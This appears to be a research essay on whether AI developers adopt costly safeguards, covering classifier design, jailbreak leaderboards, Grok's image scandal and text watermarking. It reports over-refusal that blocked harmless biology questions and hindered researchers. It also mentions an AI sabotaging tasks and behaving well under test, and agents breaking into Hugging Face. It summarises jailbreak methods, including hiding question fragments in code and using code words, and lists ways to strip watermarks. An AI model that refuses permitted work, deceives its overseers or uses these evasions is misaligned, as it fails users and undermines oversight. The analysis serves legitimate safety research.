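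No law required Anthropic to keep the promise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical EA Forum post from the day of the launch, points out that such policies were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI. Anthropic also decided for itself what the promise required. Its safeguards report acknowledges that the promise could be read as covering every path to harm or as requiring complete effectiveness. The company took it to require "significant obstacles" to the most likely paths, partly because a stricter reading would impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

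Anthropic's first classifiers on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. They were smaller than those in the public trial, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. It described the added computing only as "moderate", so the 23.7% measured in a test may be higher than the figure in deployment. That percentage also excludes other expenses, such as slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards of up to $26,000 for new jailbreaks, firms hired to watch black markets, and staff to vet customers who needed an exemption.

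### How the computing cost fell

Anthropic's researchers then looked for ways around their own system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that worked. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a forbidden question through a long block of computer code and asks the model to put them together. In the other, the attacker has the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals, so that a classifier reading only the answer does not flag it.

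(Such tricks also make the model stupider. Two of them cut Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.)

The researchers addressed this with the improved classifier mentioned earlier, which reads the answer together with the question but needs more compute. To reduce the compute, they put a lighter classifier in front, which checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe.

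A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues give an example for an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. In the final design, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system decides whether to block it using a weighted average of the two scores. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

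| System | Computing, compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Opus 4's traffic. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running a model would pay an extra $237 million at the original rate of 23.7%, and $10 million at the new one. The two percentages refer to different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a more expensive model, but the direct comparison in the table shows that the overhead fell nearly thirtyfold.

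The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The previous generation in the table refused only 0.073%, so much of that drop came from earlier changes or a different way of measuring. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. No tester found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, but paid testers had also found none in the two-stage system before outside experts with automated tools found some. The safer conclusion is that the classifiers now need far less compute and are not noticeably weaker.

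Anthropic had thus put into use the kind of probe that Zou and colleagues tested as an alternative to circuit breakers.

### Harmless questions and lost customers

By 2026 wrongly blocked questions had replaced computing as the classifiers' main drawback. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a model that it had considered too dangerous for general release. Fable's classifiers covered nearly all of biology and chemistry, whereas those for earlier models had covered only a narrow class of weapons questions. Whenever a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a weaker Claude model.

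A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and got an answer from the weaker model. The newsletter's article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the filters as almost certainly stricter than those on any other leading model.

Anthropic had done this on purpose. Fable could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and harmless research can look a lot like weapons work. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from studying the part of a snake's venom that makes blood pressure crash. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so the company started with a crude one.

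Most customers hardly noticed the classifiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives early figures showing that over 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. Biologists were affected most. In August a rewritten constitution cut the number of switches for biology by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about another 40% with Fable 5.2 in November. The remaining blocks, about 9% of the original number if the two figures are comparable, still include most biology research tasks.

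The classifiers also have less obvious drawbacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that customers pay for a biology question even if the system blocks it before Fable writes anything, and that files and web pages Fable reads can trigger the classifiers, just as the user's own message can. Independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their test questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

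The safeguards also lower the scores that Anthropic uses to sell the model. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On one coding test in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. The safeguards against hacking, rather than those for biology, probably explain most of that gap. Fable was still well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3%. A company with that lead can more easily give up five points than one level with its rivals.

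Vetted scientists can apply to use Mythos for their research, which recovers part of the lost business but requires Anthropic to check applicants. Anthropic runs classifiers on its top model and also on every request to Opus 5 and 5.5. The 1% figure for computing comes from classifiers with a much narrower task than Fable's, so it may not hold for the newer ones. By late 2026, checking a message took far less computing than before, but Anthropic had many more subjects to guard because its models were more capable.

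### What to infer from one willing developer

The third step of the pessimists' argument, that developers did not adopt robustness methods, is false of constitutional classifiers at Anthropic. Anthropic adopted them with no law requiring it and before anyone had shown that AI could help people make such weapons. How much computing a method needed was also a poor guide to whether developers would adopt it. Classifiers that had needed nearly a quarter more computing went into a flagship product, while circuit breakers, which needed no extra computing, apparently did not. That fits Shah's account of integration, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the classifiers had survived a serious attempt to break them.

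A pessimist can answer that Anthropic is unusually concerned with safety. The person who made the estimate for human monitoring of ChatGPT had already expected this of Anthropic, so its adoption of the classifiers confirms something many pessimists were ready to accept. Anthropic isn't quite alone, since OpenAI also screens for dangerous biology in two stages, but we can't infer from one company's choice what its less cautious competitors would do.

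The safeguard also partly protects Anthropic itself, since newspapers would name the company and victims' families would sue it if a terrorist used Claude to make a weapon. The classifiers had a more immediate commercial use as well, because they let Anthropic sell models that its own policy would otherwise have kept off the market. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the probability that a developer is unwilling fell to 0.06 after one adoption. That example assumed an unwilling developer would adopt the method 5% of the time. If fear of lawsuits and eagerness to launch raise that rate to 50%, the probability falls only to 0.41.

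I would put more weight on the promise than on the classifiers.

 

Anthropic made the promise in 2023, when universal jailbreaks were easy to find and nobody knew how to stop them. It had therefore committed to either solving a problem of unknown difficulty or holding back its best models. The weakness of such a promise is that Anthropic also decides when it has kept it.

Whether the same thing could happen with alignment depends partly on whether the extra compute and the loss of capability can be limited to a small share of exchanges. Anthropic limited them by running a check that uses very little compute on every exchange, running a more compute-intensive check on about one exchange in twenty, and using a weaker model for a few subjects. That works because weapons questions have a recognisable subject. A misaligned model might cheat on any task, including ordinary programming, so there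 may be no subject to hand over to a weaker model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a constitution could also cover misaligned behaviour, but they tested only for misuse.

The classifiers now need less computing, which should encourage anyone who expects a high alignment tax, because early estimates of that tax may come from equally wasteful prototypes. But Anthropic never released the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. It deployed the method only after making its drawbacks tolerable. In Christiano's terms, Anthropic mostly reduced the tax instead of paying it, so this case doesn't show what the company would do if a dangerous model were ready to sell and the only working safeguard still ruined the product.

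## Four developers with similar methods and different safeguards

By the summer of 2026, any developer could read how its competitors had built the strongest safeguards. Anthropic had published two papers on constitutional classifiers. OpenAI had described how it trains models to reason about its safety rules before answering, and how it trains one model to attack another so that the second learns to resist. Both companies kept their training data and code private, so a competitor still had to produce its own. But a developer whose chatbot was easy to jailbreak could no longer blame a lack of working methods. Differences between developers at that point are therefore better evidence of what each was willing to do than their responses to a single disputed defence.

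### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The study combined 67 simple jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

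The attacks used 360 harmful requests, split evenly among biology, chemistry, explosives, cybersecurity, and radiological and nuclear weapons. Half were technical questions that didn't mention a harmful purpose, and the other half made the purpose clear.

Sending every request with every attack to all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers tested the attacks in stages. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining attacks on 24 more requests with the same cutoff, and then on all 72 in the domain. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if the model gave detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of those 72.

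| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok were universal in at least one domain, as were nearly half of those on Gemini. A search of 1,000 random combinations found none that worked on Claude or GPT. If even 0.3% of combinations had worked on either model, a search of that size would have found at least one about 95% of the time.

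The dollar figures are less certain. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the two lowest are just the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker who stops at the first jailbreak confirmed to be reliable would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, across domains other than biology. The models ranked in the same order under every assumption the researchers tried.

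Gemini and Grok could tell that the requests were harmful. When the researchers asked each model whether a responsible assistant should refuse them, Gemini marked all 360 as harmful and Grok marked 359. Nobody checked whether the answers would have worked in practice, so the test measures how often the safeguards failed, not how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

### Attacks that adapt, and newer models

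Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these are more powerful but cost much more to run. A zero in the table therefore doesn't guarantee safety. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that by early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave's team typically needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models.

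The differences between developers persist when attackers adapt. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* covers 15 slightly older closed models, which the company's researchers attacked over several turns, adjusting their approach as they went. The success rate ranged from 8% to 88%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives 11% to 16% for the Claude models, nearly 25% for GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its rate. Nova 2 Lite, a small Amazon model, had the lowest rate, although it had done rather badly against single messages. In August, the security company F5's monthly ranking, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

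In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office secretly tried to get Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to help plan an attack using explosives or an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got usable information from each, including the leaders' models, in under 12 hours. The office agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the four.

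All four developers have released newer models since July. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The best recent evidence about Google's models concerns a different danger, instructions hidden in material that a customer's AI agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Gemini 4 models resisted these attacks best in Gray Swan's tests, where the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

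Google can evidently build very robust models. But its success against agent hijacking, which harms its paying customers, does not show that it has closed the gap on misuse that harms strangers, such as making a chemical weapon.

### Why biology was different

Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Grok 4.5 had a universal jailbreak in biology, though both had many in every other domain. Another measurement by Timm and colleagues partly explains this difference. They sent the same requests without any jailbreak and counted how many the developer's system blocked before the model began to answer. The figures below average the technical and the openly malicious requests.

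| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemistry | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Google's filter blocked nearly every dangerous biology request but almost nothing else. Its models still refused most of the other requests when no jailbreak was used, but jailbreaks overcame those refusals. OpenAI's system also blocked few chemistry or explosives requests at the filter stage, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks. A developer could therefore protect these domains without adopting Anthropic's policy of blocking everything related to them.

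The grading may exaggerate the contrast slightly. In a sample that people also checked, the automated graders missed a third of the successful biology answers, more than in any other domain, which made the 75% threshold harder to reach. But the blocking figures do not depend on those graders, and ten attacks on the earlier Grok 4.3 still reached the threshold in biology.

On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave suggested that harmful questions may be easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. Specialists have sorted biological questions into those anyone may ask, those for trusted researchers, and those a model should never answer. The names of chemical weapons are in international treaties, and the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, which overlaps with ordinary industry.

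This can explain some hesitation over technical questions, but Gemini and Grok also failed on requests that stated a malicious purpose. These requests made up half of each domain's total, so an attack had to succeed on at least half of them to reach 75% overall. Chemical companies don't need answers about how to kill a crowd. The boundary in biology is not so clear either. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* describes how Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control during a hantavirus outbreak.

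Gleave also pointed out that developers had started with biology, which many of their voluntary commitments covered. He estimated that a safeguard takes about a year of testing and revision to become fairly robust, so a developer that started with biology would have robust safeguards there first. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) came out of this early work on biology.

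That explains the order in which developers worked better than it explains how little Google and SpaceXAI had done elsewhere. Anthropic had deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI had deployed a layered defence in July 2025, a year or more before FAR.AI's tests. SpaceXAI had also just shown that it could improve its safeguards in a domain. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that the expert found in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

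The remaining explanation, which Gleave offered as a guess from outside, is that small, busy teams may never have prioritized the other domains (chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Extending a filter to chemistry requires no new invention, but developers have to produce examples, perhaps hire chemists to check them, and make sure that the filter doesn't block students' homework. Labenz, the host, doubted that these subjects brought in enough revenue to explain the gap.

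Cybersecurity is different because selling coding assistants is a large part of the business, and writing an attack can look much like ordinary programming. A developer that blocks too many coding requests loses customers. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that risk, but a competitor's reluctance to do so is understandable.

How developers respond to jailbreak reports also suggests what they prioritize. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Answering such a message takes an employee a few minutes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may avoid acknowledging a flaw because a written record could help someone sue it. A company that keeps quiet for that reason is still putting its legal position ahead of fixing the problem.

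Gleave has seen developers disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. One treated a jailbreak as an emergency, and another told his team that the same kind of result was not on its road map. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), but it covers only cyberattacks.

An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a bomb or a nerve agent, so a developer with few safety staff should probably begin with biology, and giving chemistry a low priority need not mean indifference. In the adoption rule, the expected benefit B is smaller for the other weapons. But R and I are also smaller once a company has a working biology filter to extend and the extension would inconvenience few customers. For Google and SpaceXAI, low willingness to pay for protection against these weapons is a more plausible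 explanation here than it was for circuit breakers or tamper resistance, though it is still an inference because neither company has published what the extra protection would have cost it.

### Effort, capability and Gleave's change of mind

The UK AI Security Institute has evidence against the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI did better simply because they had more capable models, which are better at detecting tricks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in 10 minutes with an attack already in public use, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one.

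In the attack competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies's most persuasive comparison involves a single model, which took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biology requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the difference must come from where its developer had focused its work.

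Davies acknowledged that hours of work by one expert team are a rough measure. The team also eventually broke every model it tried. But the leaderboard fits his view that investment matters more than capability. Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four to jailbreak, although the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reported that it had the second-best score on a coding benchmark. A newer model can even have weaker safeguards than its predecessor. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini had become more willing.

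Gleave used to think that attackers had the advantage, but now thinks defenders have it for this kind of misuse, because misusing a chatbot this way is harder than fooling an image classifier, which only requires changing one answer. To get help with a weapon, an attacker needs the model to interpret the project correctly and keep helping for thousands of words without refusing or triggering any of the separate monitors around it. Gleave's team can usually get past a model's own refusals, but finds it very hard to keep the harmful plan out of the model's written reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

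Despite his optimism, he expects a determined government or a rich criminal gang to get through today's best safeguards. He also doesn't think safeguards can settle how to handle knowledge with both good and bad uses. For example, he said that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people analysing the attack had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused their requests.

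### The least willing developer

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." If so, the four companies made different choices, and any general claim that developers will or won't adopt robustness methods is false for some of them. Such a claim may not even hold across teams at one company, since Google's safeguards were strong for biology and weak for explosives. Willingness to adopt these methods has to be estimated separately for each developer and each danger.

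The risk of misuse depends much more on the developer least willing to adopt safeguards than on the average developer, because someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok a minute later. If most of the people a careful developer turns away get the same help elsewhere, its safeguards protect its reputation more than they protect the public. A developer that cares mainly about the public then has less reason to pay for safeguards, unless its model can do things that the others can't.

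Misalignment is somewhat different because it doesn't require an attacker to find the weakest model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of four developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster with a misaligned system, and that three of them adopt a method that cuts this to 0.1%. The chance of at least one disaster falls from about 3.9% to 1.3%. The three developers have removed about two thirds of the risk, far more than they could against an attacker free to choose the fourth developer's model. But more than three quarters of the remaining risk comes from the fourth developer, which didn't adopt the method.

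The Center for AI Safety placed SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 only months behind the leading models, so the least willing company can't be assumed to be too far behind to build anything so dangerous. If a costly alignment method becomes necessary, the leading companies may have only those months to show that it works and get the others to adopt it.

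## Safeguards adopted under law or public pressure

A developer that won't adopt a safeguard on its own may do so under pressure from a government or the public. In January 2026 SpaceXAI, then called xAI, restricted its chatbot within days of a scandal over sexualised images of real people. OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text for about three years but began using one only after a European law required it. Both companies could have adopted a workable safeguard earlier, so the timing of their decisions helps to show what persuaded them.

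### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok to undress strangers in photographs. Grok has its own account on X, so the altered pictures appeared in public. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, also received reports of sexualised images of children.

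Blocking such requests required no new research. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, says in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* that most AI providers don't want these images and "already have measures in place". For xAI, the drawback of blocking them was probably commercial. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) mentions a "Spicy Mode", so permissiveness was part of what the company offered.

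Regulators reacted quickly. By 7 January the UK's data protection authority had asked X and xAI what they were doing to comply with the law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, called British moves against the service "any excuse for censorship".

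On 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, X gave way and announced that it had stopped all users, including paying ones, from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal (quoted in *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

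The restrictions had gaps from the start. They reportedly covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok Assistant on X. Taylor Wessing cites reports that, on the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the announcement that day but kept its investigation open.

Accounts of what happened afterwards differ. According to Politico, as summarised in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, Grok allowed the images only briefly. But Tech Policy Press reported, while European lawmakers were working on a ban, that Grok was still producing sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Both accounts can be right if xAI stopped most of the public undressing of strangers but left other ways to make sexualised images. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*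 (2026) attributes the obscene images to a loophole created by updates to Grok's editing tools. A developer can unintentionally weaken a safeguard by adding a feature, so one successful test doesn't show that the safeguard will last.

### The European ban

The scandal also led EU negotiators to agree in May 2026 to ban AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

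The EU's ban covers more than apps built to undress people in images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that companies also may not put a system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. This rule applies to general chatbots like Grok. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so developers don't yet have its final view of how the ban applies.

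Enforcement began weakly. On the day the ban took effect, a German think tank could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU, according to UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

A first-day count is a harsh test. It is also better evidence about small websites, whose owners may be hard to find, than about a company like SpaceXAI, which has a large European business to lose. Gregorová expected the ban to place very little burden on most providers because they already complied. Among large developers, the ban should therefore mainly affect the few that had not adopted the safeguard voluntarily.

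### The text watermark that OpenAI held back

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. A language model often has several good candidates for the next word and normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether a text contains it.

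In a simplified example, the key gives each of two equally good words a number between 0 and 1, and the model always picks the word with the higher number. The chosen words' numbers average about 0.5 in text that a person wrote and about 0.67 in watermarked text. This gap is just under three standard deviations after 25 choices and nearly six after 100. Detection is therefore more reliable on long passages. It is less reliable on computer code and factual statements, where the model has fewer free choices.

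In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had built a watermarking tool but not released it. The tool had been ready for about a year, and staff had argued about it for two years, according to Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper. Internal documents described the watermark as 99.9% effective, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI scraps ChatGPT watermarking plans*, but that figure means little without the length of the passages and the amount of editing.

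In April 2023, a survey that OpenAI commissioned showed support for a detection tool by four to one worldwide, according to the Journal article that Willison (2024) quotes. But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if OpenAI added a watermark. Digital Trends adds that 69% thought a detection tool would be unreliable and would probably lead to false accusations of cheating.

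In public, OpenAI gave other reasons. In an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the company wrote that its watermark survived paraphrasing but that users could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between words and then deleting those characters. OpenAI also worried that a watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, and that even a low rate of false alarms would add up across a large volume of text.

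If a watermark detector wrongly flags one unmarked passage in a hundred, a university that checks 50,000 essays that students wrote themselves will flag about 500 of them. OpenAI's earlier detector, which looked for signs of AI writing without any watermark, mislabelled 9% of human text and recognised only 26% of AI text.

Ease of removal is a less convincing reason, because it did not stop OpenAI from marking pictures. Early in 2024 the company began attaching signed metadata, a record of where a file came from, to all images from DALL·E 3, although it acknowledged that people could remove it. OpenAI distinguished this from marking text on the grounds that signed metadata can't produce a false alarm. Fear of false accusations may explain why the company treated text differently, but so may fear of losing customers, who have more reason to hide help with an essay than with an illustration.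 An outsider can't tell how much each fear mattered.

Google, by contrast, adopted a text watermark, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes Google's main test. Google watermarked some of the answers its Gemini chatbot gave real users and found no statistically significant difference between their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and those for ordinary answers. Google has since built SynthID into Gemini and released the text version for others to use (InfoQ, 2026). The test showed that users don't notice a loss of quality, but not whether they would stay if they thought a teacher could catch them, which was the commercial danger in OpenAI's survey.

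### What the marking laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", which gives developers considerable discretion. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compares existing text watermarks against these four criteria and concludes that none yet meets all of them. A study for the European Commission (2026) called the existing techniques promising. Neither the law nor the accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a minimum detection rate, and the code exempts free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Around 190 organisations had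 signed the code by the end of July.

China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and require visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Developers can comply without a statistical watermark, and someone who copies a few paragraphs into a new document can leave both labels behind. In 2025 state legislators postponed California's AI Transparency Act until 2 August 2026. It covers pictures, video and audio but not text. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to mark AI-generated content. Of these laws, only the European one gave developers a strong reason to watermark the words themselves.

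### How developers complied

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry a version of Google's watermark, and said the reason was to comply with the AI Act. The watermark has a negligible effect on speed and does not raise the price, and in Anthropic's own tests it made no difference to writing quality.

OpenAI followed on 5 October with a watermark called textGrain, which it describes in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). ChatGPT users get it only in the EU. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can switch it on for some of those models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the watermark detector.

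OpenAI's own tests, which Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports, show how well the watermark works when the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages. It recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on subjects such as psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, but far fewer on mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, editing weakened the signal sharply:

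| Words replaced with synonyms | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| None | about 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Modest editing weakens detection so much because each choice depends on the words before it. If the key uses the four preceding words, the detector can check a choice only when all five words are intact. Randomly replacing 10% of words leaves about 59% of the choices checkable (0.9⁵), and replacing 25% leaves about 24% (0.75⁵).

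Anthropic's watermark has similar weaknesses. Heavy rewriting can remove it, and it may appear in text that Claude only proofread or translated, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes. CREATe, a copyright research centre, expects such watermarks to produce both false positives and false negatives.

Whether the watermark is an effective safeguard depends on its purpose. It could help a researcher estimate how much of the internet comes from chatbots, since most people don't bother to disguise their text. It will do little against a propagandist who rewords everything, and a French teacher can't check an essay with a detector that only researchers may use. OpenAI's default settings also exclude users outside the EU. The watermark may still satisfy the EU's rule. In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports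 that outside researchers had only just gained access to textGrain and had not begun testing it, and that the law still has no measurable threshold to test it against.

OpenAI's caution is partly reasonable, because a public detector would let people make false accusations and would help attackers find edits that defeat the watermark. But a company that only wanted to comply would have made much the same choices.

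### Law, reputation and proof

Where companies apply safeguards helps separate the effect of law from that of reputation. News of the Grok pictures spread worldwide, so a company worried only about its reputation would have blocked them everywhere. X blocked at least some of them only where they were illegal, and Crowell & Moring describes even the limit on editing clothes as applying only in those places. OpenAI turned its text watermark on by default only in the EU. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

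Public anger had a less direct effect. Britain already had its Online Safety Act when people began using Grok to digitally undress strangers. The outcry gave Ofcom a reason to use the Act and European legislators a reason to write a new ban. Without the outcry, the Act might have had little effect on X.

Proof that a safeguard worked seems to have mattered least. xAI could see that other companies blocked such images. OpenAI could see by 2024 that Google had watermarked Gemini's answers without annoying users, and still waited two years. These cases count against the expectation that developers will adopt a good method soon after someone demonstrates it, although Google did adopt text watermarking before the European duty applied.

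The AI Act raised P, the outside pressure in the adoption rule, and probably also lowered R, the running cost. A ChatGPT user who disliked watermarks in 2024 could have moved to a competitor that had none. By August 2026, Anthropic could tell its customers that other major developers would be marking their text too, so an unhappy customer had fewer alternatives, though they could still run an open-weight model without a watermark. A similar rule for alignment could also lower the running cost, because part of the alignment tax may be business lost to less careful competitors.

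OpenAI's long delay in releasing its watermark is useful evidence for the prediction that developers will refuse costly alignment methods. Engineers had finished the watermark and it needed hardly any computing, but OpenAI held it back, apparently in part for fear of losing users. The benefit would have been modest and gone mostly to teachers and readers, and the lack of a watermark was unlikely to cause any deaths. The delay therefore suggests that OpenAI would not risk losing customers for a small public benefit, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would refuse to take that risk to prevent a disaster.

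### Pressure on a hidden problem

Anyone with an account could check whether Grok would still generate images that undressed people. If a filter fails on one request in ten, a journalist who tries 30 requests has about a 96% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture, and can publish the result the next day. The people in the pictures can also recognise themselves and complain.

Hidden misalignment may lead to neither customer complaints nor regulatory fines. Suppose a coding agent sabotages one task in 100,000. An inspector who examines 10,000 tasks and never misses sabotage will still find none about 90% of the time. If the model can tell when someone is testing it and behaves well then, further tests will not help. Customers won't complain about damage they haven't noticed, and a regulator who can't distinguish a well-aligned model from a deceptive one can't fine a developer for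 releasing the deceptive one.

Optimists can reply that incidents and outside audits will make misalignment visible, as incidents have already started to do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could understand that something had gone wrong without a theory of deceptive AI.

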